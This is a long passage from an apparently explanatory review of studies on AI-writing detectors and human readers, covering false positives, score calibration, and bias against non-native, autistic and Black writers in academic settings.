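A short text gives a detector less evidence, as Chakraborty and colleagues' reading of the limit would suggest. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) notes that accuracy drops sharply for short responses. When Jabarian and Imas separately tested passages of fewer than 50 words, Pangram's false positive rate rose to as much as 2.5 percent in one genre and GPTZero's to 3.3 percent. Originality returned an error for some passages because they were too short.

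These rates are rough because they come from only 160 human passages spread over several genres, but the direction isn't surprising. Detectors are poorly suited to short texts, such as a test answer, a course forum post, or a single suspicious paragraph from a longer essay. A teacher who pastes in only the part that looks odd gives the detector less text to judge and also selects the part most likely to be flagged.

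### Mixed and polished texts

Tests of accuracy usually compare fully human texts with fully AI ones, but students often hand in something in between. Adam and colleagues give the example of a student's response that begins "The author gave a loving mood in the memoir" and contains many spelling mistakes. After a model polishes it, the response begins "The author creates a warm, loving tone in the memoir". The model has largely rewritten the sentences, but the observations and evidence are still the student's.

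GPTZero has a separate label for human drafts polished with AI. In the company's own test on 4,631 polished texts, it correctly identified 4,175, or about 90 percent. It labelled 247 as simply AI and 205 as human. But GPTZero's general "AI" label includes polished drafts, so a teacher who looks only at that label can't tell whether a student used AI to polish an essay or to write it.

Detectors flag a text more often when AI has supplied more of its wording. In a study by Karr and colleagues, detectors often missed abstracts that AI had polished. When a language model wrote new abstracts from the articles alone, Pangram missed fewer than 3 percent of them and GPTZero missed about 15 percent.

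Estimates of how much of an essay AI wrote can also be too high or too low. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) reports a study in which Lucky Atamhenwan, a researcher at Central Queensland University, ran 81 sample essays through Turnitin. Turnitin flagged none of the fully human essays. It often overestimated the AI share when AI had written between 15 and 40 percent of an essay, and consistently underestimated it when AI had written between 70 and 100 percent.

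Turnitin replied that papers with more AI text did get higher scores, and that artificial mixtures may behave differently from real student work. It also said it tests to keep false positives below 1 percent and doesn't report shares under 20 percent, accepting that it will miss some AI text. The study is small, but its pattern matters in misconduct cases. If Turnitin reports that an essay is 50 percent AI, the true share could be 30 percent, and a school that bases penalties on the percentage could punish a student for sentences they wrote.

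### What does "98 percent AI" mean?

A score of "98 percent AI" could mean several things besides a 98 percent chance that AI wrote the text, which is how most people would read it. Schnell's list includes the share of sentences that look like AI, a rank among some collection of texts, and a raw score that a company has converted to a percentage. The 64 percent that Turnitin gave Emily's essay, in the case described earlier, was meant as a share of the text, not the chance that she had cheated.

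Adam and colleagues note that a score of 50 percent could mean a 100 percent probability that AI wrote half the text, or a 50 percent probability that it wrote all of it. GPTZero separates the two by giving probabilities for "human", "AI" and "mixed". Even so, GPTZero disputed whether Jabarian and Imas, two economists who study detectors, had used the right number, so a busy teacher could easily use the wrong one.

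A very high score doesn't rule out a mistake. In Jabarian and Imas's test, GPTZero's false positive rate was 0.7 percent whether they set the cut-off at 0.1 or at 0.9. So all of the human passages it wrongly flagged, about 14, had scores of at least 0.9. The detector tended to give scores near the top or bottom of its scale, whether it was right or wrong.

A score of 98 percent is a trustworthy probability only if about 98 of every 100 texts with that score are AI. Statisticians call such a score calibrated. On GPTZero's own benchmark, Adam and colleagues report an average gap of 7 percentage points between the detector's stated confidence and how often it was right, measured after an adjustment that changes low-confidence "AI" and "mixed" results to "human" to protect honest writers. Calibration also depends on the mix of texts. GPTZero's main internal test set is 40 percent human, 40 percent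 AI and 20 percent mixed, and a score calibrated on such a set would overstate the chance of AI in a class where almost nobody uses it.

### A detector doesn't measure ability

Even a perfectly calibrated score would not resolve the teacher's original doubt. A classifier is trained on labels for where a text came from, not how good it is or what its author can do. A brilliant essay and a dreadful one can therefore both score 2 percent if people wrote them, or 98 percent if a chatbot did.

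Even if a detector correctly gives the essay marked 80 a score of 98 percent, the student may still be able to write an essay that good, just as some of the master's applicants with flagged essays had high verbal test scores. A score of 2 percent wouldn't show that the student can write at that level, because another person may have written the essay. To find out, the teacher needs to see the student write, or hear them explain and extend the argument.

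## Which honest writers do detectors flag most?

Detectors may repeatedly flag some people because of their ordinary writing style. Most research on which writers are affected focuses on people who write English as a second language.

### The TOEFL essays

The best-known evidence dates from March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang et al. (2023) tested seven widely used detectors, including GPTZero and Originality, on 91 human-written TOEFL essays. The essays came from a Chinese education forum and were written in 2020 or earlier, so ChatGPT could not have written them. On average, the detectors labelled 61.2 percent of them AI-generated, compared with 5.2 percent of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. All seven detectors flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and only 2 of the 91 got a "human" label from every detector.

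Liang and colleagues traced the problem to perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. Someone with a small English vocabulary has fewer ways to finish a sentence, and the words they know best are usually common ones, which a language model also rates as likely. If a model gives each word of a five-word phrase a probability of 0.25, the phrase has a perplexity of 4. If a writer with a larger vocabulary replaces one of the words with a rarer one that has a probability of 0.001, the perplexity rises to about 12. (The numbers are invented, and they ignore the new word's effect on the words after it.) A detector that treats low perplexity as a sign of AI will therefore tend to flag writers with smaller vocabularies.

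Consistent with this explanation, the 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the others. Liang and colleagues also found a difference among skilled writers. They studied the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted by the ICLR conference, all submitted before ChatGPT came out. Authors based in countries where English is not the main language wrote more predictable abstracts, even when their papers had similar review scores, although the difference was only just statistically significant.

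To test the explanation, Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to give the TOEFL essays the vocabulary of a native speaker. The average share of essays flagged fell from 61.2 to 11.8 percent. They then had ChatGPT simplify the eighth-graders' vocabulary, and the share rose from 5.2 to 56.7 percent. The second result is ambiguous because ChatGPT had reworded the essays, and the detectors may have been responding to that rewording. The first result is more convincing, since ChatGPT's rewording should have made the TOEFL essays look more like AI writing, not less.

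The study was small, and all of its second-language essays came from one forum. Most of its detectors also relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. But its result still shapes what people believe about detectors. A systematic review of AI in medical education, *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, combines six experiments and reports a median false positive rate of 55.7 percent for non-native writers and 3.2 percent for native ones. It concludes that a non-native student is about 17 times as likely to face a false accusation over a single submission. That ratio describes the detectors in those experiments and does not necessarily hold for every detector a school might buy.

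### Tests that found no bias

Yang Jiang and colleagues (2024) at ETS, the testing organisation, got a very different result with essays from the GRE, the graduate admissions test. They built their own detectors for ChatGPT essays. The detectors were nearly 100 percent accurate, and the researchers found no evidence of bias against non-native speakers.

*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, a chapter by another ETS researcher, helps to explain why. In a standardised exam, the testing company knows the questions in advance and has many genuine answers from people who took the test under supervision. A detector trained on those answers can learn how candidates with limited English write. Perplexity can still be useful in this setting. The chapter's own detectors use only perplexity measures, calculated with GPT-2, and they perform very well on essays by the model they were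 trained on. A detector whose human training essays include plenty of predictable prose is less likely to mistake such prose for AI writing than one trained mainly on fluent native writing.

Outside the exam room, Isley and colleagues found no higher false positive rate for international applicants to the American master's program, or for applicants who had submitted scores from TOEFL or IELTS, another English exam. In the three years before applicants could have used ChatGPT, GPTZero's strictest setting wrongly flagged an average of 0.8 percent of them. About half of the applicants had studied at institutions abroad. Even if everyone wrongly flagged had been an international applicant, the rate in that group would have been about 1.6 percent, compared with 61 percent for the TOEFL essays.

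GPTZero made so few errors on these applicants (a few dozen at most) that a modest difference between the groups could have gone unnoticed. The applicants also probably write English better than the average TOEFL candidate, since they were applying to a competitive master's program in English. They had time to revise, too.

### What human editing does to a score

A comparison between groups of writers always leaves some doubt, because the groups may also differ in age, topic or purpose. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) avoided this problem by comparing two versions of the same document. They used 135,389 pairs of documents from 2018 to 2025 from the records of Wordvice, a company that edits academic English. Each pair consisted of a manuscript by a non-native writer and the version returned by a native-speaking editor. Slightly more than half were academic papers, and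 more than a third were admissions documents. The editors could use AI tools to catch mechanical errors such as wrong punctuation, but the company prohibited them from using AI to rewrite anything.

Park and colleagues ran both versions through 13 freely available detectors. For the documents from 2018 to 2022, they counted every "AI" label as a false positive. This table shows eight of the detectors:

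| Detector | Type | Originals wrongly flagged | Edited versions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | Word statistics | 100% | 100% |
| RoBERTa | Trained classifier | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | Trained classifier | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Model probabilities | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | Model probabilities | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | Trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| BiScope | Model probabilities | 0.6% | 0.3% |
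| Binoculars | Model probabilities | 0.0% | 0.1% |

(The paper also contains a second set of figures for the same years, which gives MAGE 21.9 percent on the originals instead of 16.7. The second set agrees with the first about which of these detectors became more suspicious after editing and which became less so.)

The same edits made a manuscript score as more AI-like on Fast-DetectGPT and more human on MAGE. Scores also moved further when editors changed more of the text. MAGE's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.03 in the fifth of documents that editors had changed least and by 0.21 in the fifth they had changed most. Still, the amount of editing explained at most about 4 percent of the variation in how far scores moved, and the shifts were large enough to matter in practice for only 7 of the 13 detectors.

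The rise in Fast-DetectGPT's flags probably differs from the TOEFL result, in which better English made essays look more human, because the English was improved in different ways. Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT for richer vocabulary, which makes a text less predictable. Editors spend much of their time correcting mistakes, and language models often give mistakes a low probability. Changing "the datas was analysed" to "the data were analysed" makes the sentence more predictable, so a detector based on word probabilities may be more likely to flag it. Park and colleagues also suggest that editing makes wording more predictable, but their evidence is only correlational.

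The rates near 100 percent are less informative than they look. The detectors score text on different scales, so Park and colleagues converted each score to a number between 0 and 1 and labelled anything above 0.5 as AI. One detector measures entropy, which is how uncertain a language model is about each next word. After the conversion, text with an entropy below 4.0 counted as AI. The manuscripts averaged about 2.7, so this detector flagged 99.8 percent of them. With a cutoff of 2.5, the average manuscript would have passed. Rates near zero can also mislead. Binoculars flagged almost none of these manuscripts, but it also missed most AI text in the tests described earlier.

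The study also included no manuscripts by native speakers, so it can't show that detectors treat non-native writers worse. It included no AI-generated texts, so it can't show whether a different cutoff would have separated them from human-written ones. It tested no commercial detector. One of the three researchers, Gahye Jeong, works for Wordvice, which has a commercial interest in how detectors treat edited prose. The study does show that careful human editing can move a score in either direction while the author and the content stay the same.

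### Autistic writers

Autistic students and academics have reported being falsely accused of using AI, which they blame on their writing style. Diagnostic manuals describe autistic language with words such as "formal", "repetitive" and "pedantic", which are also common criticisms of chatbot prose. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, looked for this problem in about 60,000 Reddit posts. One group of posts came from 13 forums for autistic people, and the other from 12 general forums where people also tell long personal stories or ask for advice. The researchers kept one post per person, removed posts that seemed to come from relatives of autistic people, and ran the rest through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise GPT-2's writing.

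The detector flagged 1.9 percent of posts from the autism forums and 1.5 percent of the others. Posts from the autism forums tended to be shorter, and this detector flags short posts more often, so Chambers and Kelley repeated the test on about 33,000 posts, all cut to exactly 300 words. The detector then wrongly flagged 1.7 percent of posts from the autism forums and 1.2 percent of the others, a difference of about five posts per thousand.

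The gap is small but statistically significant, and predictability doesn't explain it, since posts from the autism forums had about the same perplexity as the others, or slightly higher. Chambers and Kelley note that accounts of autistic language describe both stock phrases and unusual, invented ones, which might cancel out in an average. They could not verify who was autistic. Some people on the general forums surely were autistic, and some on the autism forums were not, which would make a real difference look smaller. But the two groups also wrote about different topics, which might have created part of the gap. A few recent posts may also have involved AI.

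The study tested one old detector on a collection of casual posts, so we can't infer from it how GPTZero or Turnitin would classify an autistic student's essay. It is a reason to test those detectors on such essays, and perhaps to give some weight to an autistic student's account of their own style.

### Varieties of English

Many people in Nigeria, Kenya and India grew up with English or did all their schooling in it, so "non-native" describes them badly. The explanation given for the TOEFL essays doesn't apply to them either, because it depends on a limited vocabulary. A Nigerian graduate who writes formal English may have a larger vocabulary than an American reader. If a detector did flag such a writer more often, a likelier reason would be that its training texts contained little Nigerian prose, or that formal schooling in any country encourages set phrases that chatbots also use. These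 are guesses that the studies described here were not designed to test.

*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026), a doctoral dissertation that includes the TOEFL study, describes the bias as one against writers of "non-dominant language varieties". The evidence is narrower than that, since it came from learners of English on a Chinese forum. Isley and colleagues' international applicants presumably included some people from countries where universities teach in English, but a combined figure doesn't show how GPTZero treated those applicants. Wordvice's records distinguish only between documents in American and British English.

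Researchers also have trouble deciding who counts as a native English writer. Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, criticise a study that treated affiliation with an American institution as a sign of native English, since many people at American institutions grew up speaking something else. Any school that wants to check its own detector for bias has the same problem, because easily available details such as nationality and home address are poor evidence of how someone learned to write.

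### Why the results differ so much

The studies measured different things, as a comparison of the false positive rates shows.

| Study | Human writing | Detector | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | TOEFL essays | Seven detectors, March 2023 | 61.2% on average |
| Liang and colleagues | Eighth-grade essays | The same seven | 5.2% on average |
| Park and colleagues | Manuscripts by non-native writers | 13 free detectors | 0–100% |
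| Chambers and Kelley | Posts from autism forums, 300 words | OpenAI's 2019 detector | 1.7% |
| Chambers and Kelley | Posts from general forums, 300 words | OpenAI's 2019 detector | 1.2% |
| Isley and colleagues | Admissions essays, before ChatGPT | GPTZero, strictest setting | 0.1–0.3% |

How often honest writing gets flagged depends heavily on the age and quality of the detector. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* compared a freely available detector with Pangram 4, a recent commercial one, on 20,100 web pages from a period when AI text should have been very rare. The free detector flagged 1,593 of them, or about 8 percent. Pangram flagged 2, and neither was among the 1,593.

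The type of writing can matter just as much. The RoBERTa detector in Park and colleagues' study is OpenAI's 2019 detector, or a close relative of the version that Chambers and Kelley used. It flagged 93.1 percent of the academic manuscripts but fewer than 2 percent of the Reddit posts. Differences in how the two teams set it up might explain some of that gap, but genre probably contributes too, since academic prose relies on standard phrases and people on Reddit write more loosely. A single false positive rate for all human writing would be meaningless for a detector like this one.

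Length is another reason, since detectors do worse on short texts. According to Chambers and Kelley, Turnitin responded to the TOEFL study by reporting that its own detector made significantly more errors on non-native writing only in texts under 300 words, the minimum it recommends. Turnitin was evaluating its own product, but the finding is plausible, and TOEFL essays are close to that length (those in the contest on identifying native languages averaged 316 words).

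Raising a detector's threshold, or cut-off score, can make a bias harder to see even as it grows in relative terms. Suppose learners' essays score half a standard deviation higher than native speakers' on average, and both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width. If the threshold is one standard deviation above the native speakers' average, the detector wrongly flags about 16 percent of native speakers' essays and 31 percent of learners'. If it is three standard deviations above, the rates fall to about 0.13 and 0.62 percent. A study with a few thousand essays might not detect a difference that small, but learners' essays are now nearly five times as likely to be wrongly flagged, up from about twice as likely. In a school with equal numbers of both groups, learners would make up about four-fifths of the people wrongly flagged at that threshold.

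So a detector can wrongly flag only a small share of learners even if learners make up most of the writers it wrongly flags. The evidence on current commercial detectors is consistent with that pattern, and also with no bias at all. For fairly skilled writers, texts of 250 words or more, and a strict setting, the evidence does rule out error rates close to those found in 2023. A looser setting, such as one that also counts "mixed" labels as flags, produces more false flags and so leaves more room for unequal treatment.

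None of this reassurance applies to the free detectors that teachers find through a search engine. Chambers and Kelley briefly tried one such website, and its scores matched those of OpenAI's 2019 detector to the second decimal place. A teacher who pastes a student's essay into such a site may be using software designed to recognise a model that hardly anyone uses now, and would have no way to tell from the result.

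### Plain prose and polished prose

In 2023, a language learner could make a false flag less likely by having ChatGPT improve a text's vocabulary. Now doing so makes a flag more likely. Du and Koga discuss an experiment in which a detector classified 97 to 100 percent of human-written scientific letters as human, but flagged 75 to 85 percent of them after ChatGPT had polished them. Karr and colleagues warn that the risk is greater for learners who also use AI for translation.

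As with any polished text, these flags are right about the wording but don't show who supplied the ideas. Karr and colleagues found that more than 96 percent of the rewrites that the detectors had labelled AI evaded both Pangram and GPTZero after "humanisation", a further rewrite meant to disguise AI text. A learner who openly uses AI to fix grammar is therefore much more likely to be flagged than someone who has a chatbot write the whole essay and then disguises it.

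Human readers tend to make the opposite error. They suspect a learner's essay when the English is better than they expected from that person, and seldom because it is too plain. What they expect may depend on the writer's name, which the next section discusses. A student who leaves out articles in a supervised exam may hand in a take-home essay with every article in place, after a week with a dictionary and help from a friend. Native speakers gain less from that kind of help with their English, so the gap between honest supervised and unsupervised work is probably wider for learners, and a teacher who compares the two will have more occasions to doubt learners.

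The same student can run into both errors. If she hands in the plain version, an outdated detector may flag it. If a tutor edits it first, a flag may become less likely or more likely, depending on how the detector works, and the teacher may decide that she couldn't have written it. Autistic writers may face a similar problem with human readers. Chambers and Kelley mention an admissions officer whose published criteria for spotting AI essays closely resembled descriptions of autistic storytelling.

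Detectors and teachers can wrongly suspect essays for different reasons, which matters when both suspect the same essay. Limited vocabulary can explain why an old detector flagged a plain essay, but it can't explain a flag on an essay that the teacher doubts because its vocabulary is too rich. The TOEFL study would be a weak defence for that student. Heavy editing by another person could explain both suspicions, though there is little evidence that human editing alone causes many flags from the best commercial detectors.

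## How well do human readers judge, and whom do they suspect?

A learner's well-edited essay may get past a good detector and still make a teacher doubt that the learner wrote it. Most tests suggest that readers aren't usually right about AI, which makes that doubt less useful as evidence. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, 4,600 people in six experiments correctly distinguished AI-written self-descriptions from human ones 50 to 52 percent of the time, about chance. Readers of poetry did slightly worse, at 46.6 percent.

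### Teachers and student essays

In early 2023, Waltzer, Cox and Heyman gave 69 high school teachers and 140 students six pairs of paragraphs (*Testing the Ability of Teachers and Students to Differentiate between Essays*, 2023). In each pair, a student had written one paragraph by hand in a supervised classroom, and ChatGPT had written the other. Teachers picked out ChatGPT's paragraph 70 percent of the time and students 62 percent. More confident participants were no more accurate, and neither experience with ChatGPT nor a background in teaching English made a detectable difference. The task was easier than a teacher's real one, because everyone knew that exactly one paragraph in each pair came from ChatGPT.

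Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Do teachers spot AI?*, showed teachers four English essays one at a time. School pupils in Germany and Switzerland had written two of them, one weak and one strong, and the researchers had told ChatGPT to write one at each level. The 89 trainee teachers labelled 45 percent of ChatGPT's essays and 46 percent of the pupils' essays as AI, so they did no better than guessing. For the 200 experienced teachers, the figures were 38 and 27 percent. The experienced teachers were right about 55 percent of the time, but on average they felt 80 percent sure.

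The experienced teachers' suspicions depended heavily on how good the essay was:

| Essay | Teachers who called it AI |
|---|---|
| Weak, by a pupil | 17.0% |
| Weak, by ChatGPT | 11.0% |
| Strong, by a pupil | 37.0% |
| Strong, by ChatGPT | 64.5% |

A pupil who wrote a strong essay was more than twice as likely to attract suspicion as one who wrote a weak essay. The teachers seem to have assumed that pupils write badly and chatbots write well, which amounts to a mismatch inference with pupils in general as the baseline. The assumption was some use with strong essays, since teachers suspected ChatGPT's 1.7 times as often as the pupils'. It was no use with weak ones, and 89 percent of ChatGPT's weak essays passed as pupils' work. A student who usually gets 55 could therefore ask a chatbot for an essay worth 55, and there would be no mismatch to notice. (Every teacher saw the same two ChatGPT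 essays, so other essays might give somewhat different percentages.)

Waltzer and colleagues found a similar pattern. People were slightly more likely to choose wrongly when the student's paragraph was good. Two teachers had graded the students' paragraphs, and the average grade was 86.7 in the pairs people got wrong and 85.5 in the pairs they got right. One participant, a teacher who scored 83 percent, explained, "I tended to think the better written paragraph was AI." That score suggests the rule can work well overall, but when it fails, the reader suspects a student who writes well. In UC San Diego's *ChatGPT Tricks Teachers*, Heyman warns that teachers may be more likely to accuse a student whose essay is well written.

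Newer tests of ordinary readers also gave poor results. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a 2025 test by Fiedler and Döpke in which 63 German university lecturers recognised 57 percent of AI texts and 64 percent of human ones. It also describes eight spine surgery specialists who couldn't tell AI-written personal statements for a training fellowship from human ones. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people gave almost identical ratings to news texts by people and by six language models. Texts by small, freely downloadable models fooled them as effectively as GPT-4o's did. The master's program admissions officers described earlier, with an AUC of 0.70, did a little better than most of these readers.

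### Readers who write with chatbots

Some people who often use chatbots for writing are much better at this. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid nine people to judge nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half the articles came from publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*, and a language model wrote the other half to match their titles. Four of the readers didn't use chatbots or used them only for tasks other than writing. On the first 60 articles, they labelled 57 percent of the AI articles as AI, but also about 52 percent of the human ones. The other five, who often used chatbots for writing and editing, caught 93 percent of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3 or 4 percent of the human ones. These five judged 300 articles in all, and their majority vote was wrong on one.

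The inexperienced readers treated a neutral tone or any fancy or uncommon word as a sign of AI. The experienced readers knew which words chatbots overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament". They had also noticed that human journalists keep writing "says", while chatbots switch to "notes" or "explains". A general feeling that the vocabulary is too advanced, like the GCSE examiner's, is closer to the inexperienced readers' method, which failed.

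Individual experts were less reliable than the majority vote, and a teacher usually judges alone. One expert, who relied too much on informality as a sign of human writing, caught only 17 percent of the articles by o1-pro, an OpenAI model that was new at the time, and none after the model had tried to disguise them. Another, who depended heavily on a mental list of AI words but had never used Claude, wrongly flagged 30 percent of the human articles in a batch that also contained Claude's.

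These results come from five people whom Russell and colleagues chose because they resembled one very good reader. The human texts were professional journalism, not student essays. The models date from 2024, so it is unclear how well the same people would do with today's models.

Experience mattered a lot here but not in Waltzer and colleagues' study, perhaps because ChatGPT was only three months old when they ran their test and few people had used it much. Using a chatbot occasionally also teaches you less about its style than editing its prose every day. Feedback may help too. WHYY's *Can teachers spot AI writing?* describes a game in which several hundred students tried to find the point where a text switched from human to machine writing. They saw the right answer after each round, and their accuracy improved substantially. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* reports that other training raised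 accuracy only to about 55 percent. Teachers seldom find out whether they guessed right, because a student who denies using AI may or may not be telling the truth.

### Does it help to know the writer?

Most of these readers were judging strangers' writing. A teacher who has marked a student's work all year has more to go on. No More Marking's *Can teachers spot a ChatGPT essay?*, which reports a test in which teachers judged essays from other schools, suggests that teachers may be better at noticing a dramatic change in the work of a pupil they know.

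Knowing the course may help as well. TESOL's *(How) Can I Tell If ChatGPT Wrote My Students' Assignments?* reports that teachers who had all taught the same writing course reached 82 percent accuracy on 30 texts, half by students on the course and half by ChatGPT. Most other groups of teachers have done worse, but these texts may have been easier to tell apart.

Some of the most careful research on markers predates ChatGPT and tests whether they can spot bought essays. Dawson and Sutherland-Smith (2018), in *Can training improve marker accuracy at detecting contract cheating?*, gave 15 experienced markers 20 assignments each from a course they marked. The researchers had bought six of the 20 from websites, and students wrote the rest. The markers caught 58 percent of the bought assignments and wrongly suspected 17 percent of the honest ones. Only 59 percent of the assignments they suspected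 were bought, even though 30 percent of the full set was. In a smaller, earlier pilot, seven psychology markers caught 62 percent of the bought assignments and wrongly suspected only 4 percent of the honest ones.

The 15 markers then attended a three-hour workshop, where they debated some of the assignments that had misled them most and learned which ones were bought. On 20 new assignments, they caught 82 percent of the bought work and wrongly suspected 13 percent of the honest work. The improvement in catching bought work was statistically significant, but the drop in false suspicions was not. The study had no control group, so practice alone might explain the gain.

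The results show that markers can notice something wrong with an assignment, but not that they can judge whether it is beyond a particular student. The researchers had removed the students' names, so the markers couldn't have recognised work that was too good for the student who submitted it. The bought work was also very poor, according to Deakin University's *Don't believe Good Morning America*, a post about the two studies.

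A trial funded by Turnitin comes closer to testing this. Twenty-four experienced markers judged bundles of 20 assignments, again including six bought ones. They then read reports from software that compares an assignment with the student's previous work, and could change their decisions. The share of bought work they caught rose from 48 to 59 percent, with no significant change in false positives. The comparison seems to have helped modestly, though a second look at the assignments may have helped too.

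None of these studies tested teachers on their own students. Teachers may be right to trust what they know about their students, but nobody has measured how much it improves their judgment. It could also mislead them, because a teacher who thinks of a student as someone who scores 55 may stop expecting better work.

The results so far translate into very different likelihood ratios:

| Readers | Texts by AI or bought, correctly suspected | Honest texts wrongly suspected | Likelihood ratio |
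|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee teachers (Fleckenstein and colleagues) | 45% | 46% | 1.0 |
| Experienced teachers (Fleckenstein and colleagues) | 38% | 27% | 1.4 |
| German lecturers (*Is it Cake or is it AI?*) | 57% | 36% | 1.6 |
| People who don't write with chatbots (Russell and colleagues) | 57% | 52% | 1.1 |
| People who often write with chatbots (Russell and colleagues) | 93% | 3–4% | 23–28 |
| Markers, before training (Dawson and Sutherland-Smith) | 58% | 17% | 3.4 |
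| Markers, after training (Dawson and Sutherland-Smith) | 82% | 13% | 6.3 |

An experienced teacher's suspicion has a ratio of only 1.4, so it should hardly change anyone's mind. A suspicion from someone who edits chatbot prose every day could be strong evidence, at least if that person has a record of being right.

### Readers who aren't looking for AI

All the readers in that table knew that some of the texts might not be genuine. By contrast, Dawson and Sutherland-Smith describe two earlier studies in which markers graded bought assignments without any warning, and none of the markers detected them. TEQSA (2022), Australia's higher education regulator, concludes that alerting staff is one of the simplest and cheapest ways to catch more bought work. *Harnessing AI in Secondary Education to Enhance Writing Competence* (2024) cites a study in which examiners failed to detect 94 percent of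 AI-generated submissions.

People reading everyday messages are just as trusting. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. The email was a thank-you note from a friend, feedback from a colleague, or an application for a job as a nanny or a data analyst. ChatGPT had generated all of the emails, but some participants were told that Alex had written every word, some that a chatbot had, and some that it could be either. The rest were told nothing about AI. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity and intelligence, which Zhu and Molnar combined into a single score with an average near zero.

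| What participants heard | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote it | −0.94 |

People who heard nothing about AI judged Alex just as favourably as those who believed Alex had written the email. When Zhu and Molnar raised the possibility of AI, impressions became a little worse. To work out how likely these participants thought it was that a chatbot had written the email, Zhu and Molnar assumed that an uncertain reader's impression is a weighted average of the two certain ones:

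implied probability of AI = (0.13 − 0.39) ÷ (−0.94 − 0.39) ≈ 0.19

The participants behaved as if the email had about a one in five chance of coming from a chatbot. Yet 45.7 percent of them had used one to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. Zhu and Molnar regard the participants' impressions as too positive. That may be right, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because someone who used AI for one message in two weeks probably wrote most of the others unaided. The survey dates from November 2024, and people may have grown more suspicious since.

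This is good news for most honest writers, whose work never raises the question. But a mismatch can raise it. A teacher may read 29 essays without thinking about AI, then reach a surprisingly good one and start looking for signs of it. From that point the teacher is more like the participants in the detection studies, who suspected many honest texts. The other 29 essays get no such scrutiny, although a chatbot may have written some of them.

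### Does the writer's name matter?

If readers suspect work that seems too good for its author, their suspicions may depend on who they think the author is. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman, 2024) reports three experiments that tested this using profiles of fictional freelance writers, each with a name, a photograph and a sample press release. People wrote all the press releases, but the researchers edited half of them to sound more like AI by adding wordy descriptions and replacing common words with rarer ones. For example, "Meet friendly villagers" became "Encounter affable villagers".

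Participants, all American adults, learned that the freelancers might have used generative AI. Each participant saw four profiles, two from each group being compared. In each pair, one press release was edited and the other was unedited. For each profile, participants said whether they thought AI had written the text, rated its quality, and said how likely they would be to hire the freelancer, from 0 to 100. The first experiment varied gender, with names such as Meredith Walsh and Brett Larsen. The second compared Black and White men, and the third compared men with East Asian names, such as Jun Liu, with White American men.

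| Experiment | Participants | Share who suspected AI | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 334 | Men 42.2%, women 35.3% | Yes |
| Race | 334 | White 40.2%, Black 37.2% | No |
| Nationality | 272 | East Asian 42.0%, White American 35.1% | Not after accounting for writing style |

People had written every press release, so all these suspicions were wrong. Participants suspected men and women about equally when the text was unedited, but not when it had the AI-like style. Kadoma and colleagues had predicted that men would attract more suspicion, because people associate men with technology. They suggest that a similar stereotype might explain the East Asian result, or that participants assumed these freelancers were not native speakers and needed help.

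The second explanation resembles a mismatch inference. If it were right, you might expect the fancier wording to raise suspicion more for Jun Liu than for Brett Larsen, but the increase was about the same for both groups. However, the experiment was fairly small, and the edits made the writing wordier, not necessarily better, so it's weak evidence of how a teacher reacts to an excellent essay by a student who struggles with English.

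Participants were less willing to hire a freelancer they suspected of using AI, whoever the freelancer was. Those who felt sure that a person had written the text put their likelihood of hiring at around 75, compared with about 40 for those who felt sure it was AI. This doesn't prove that suspicion caused the difference, because some participants may have disliked a press release first and then blamed AI.

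Kadoma and colleagues found no differences between the groups in quality ratings or hiring, but their analysis compared freelancers who attracted the same degree of suspicion. A group that attracts suspicion more often could still score lower overall. The difference would be small here, since a 7-point gap in suspicion and a 35-point drop in hiring scores would lower a group's average hiring score by only 2 or 3 points out of 100. The hiring decisions were also hypothetical.

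A survey of American teenagers suggests a much larger gap. Between March and May 2024, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies technology and young people, surveyed 1,045 parents and one teenager from each family. Among Black teenagers, 20 percent said that someone had wrongly identified their work as AI-generated, compared with 7 percent of White and 10 percent of Latino teenagers (Klein, 2024, *Black Students Are More Likely to Be Falsely Accused of Using AI*).

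These figures are self-reported. Nobody checked whether the work was the teenagers' own, and some who had used AI may have denied it. That would explain the gap only if Black teenagers were more likely to misreport, and there is no evidence of this in the survey. If about one in seven of the teenagers was Black, the 20 percent also comes from only roughly 150 people and could be off by about 6 points either way, but even about 14 percent would be above the figure for White teenagers.

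The survey can't show whether the teachers or their software caused the gap. Of the teenagers who reported a false flag, 79 percent said their work had also gone through a detector. Black pupils may attend schools that use detectors more, or their teachers may be quicker to act on a suspicion. Either could lead to more accusations against Black pupils even if readers suspect Black and White writers equally often, as Kadoma and colleagues' participants did. Those participants were also strangers judging a freelancer's press release, so they lacked a teacher's beliefs about what a particular pupil can do.

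There is even less evidence about other groups. Chambers and Kelley say the evidence that human readers mistake autistic people's writing for AI is anecdotal.

### An experiment that nobody seems to have run

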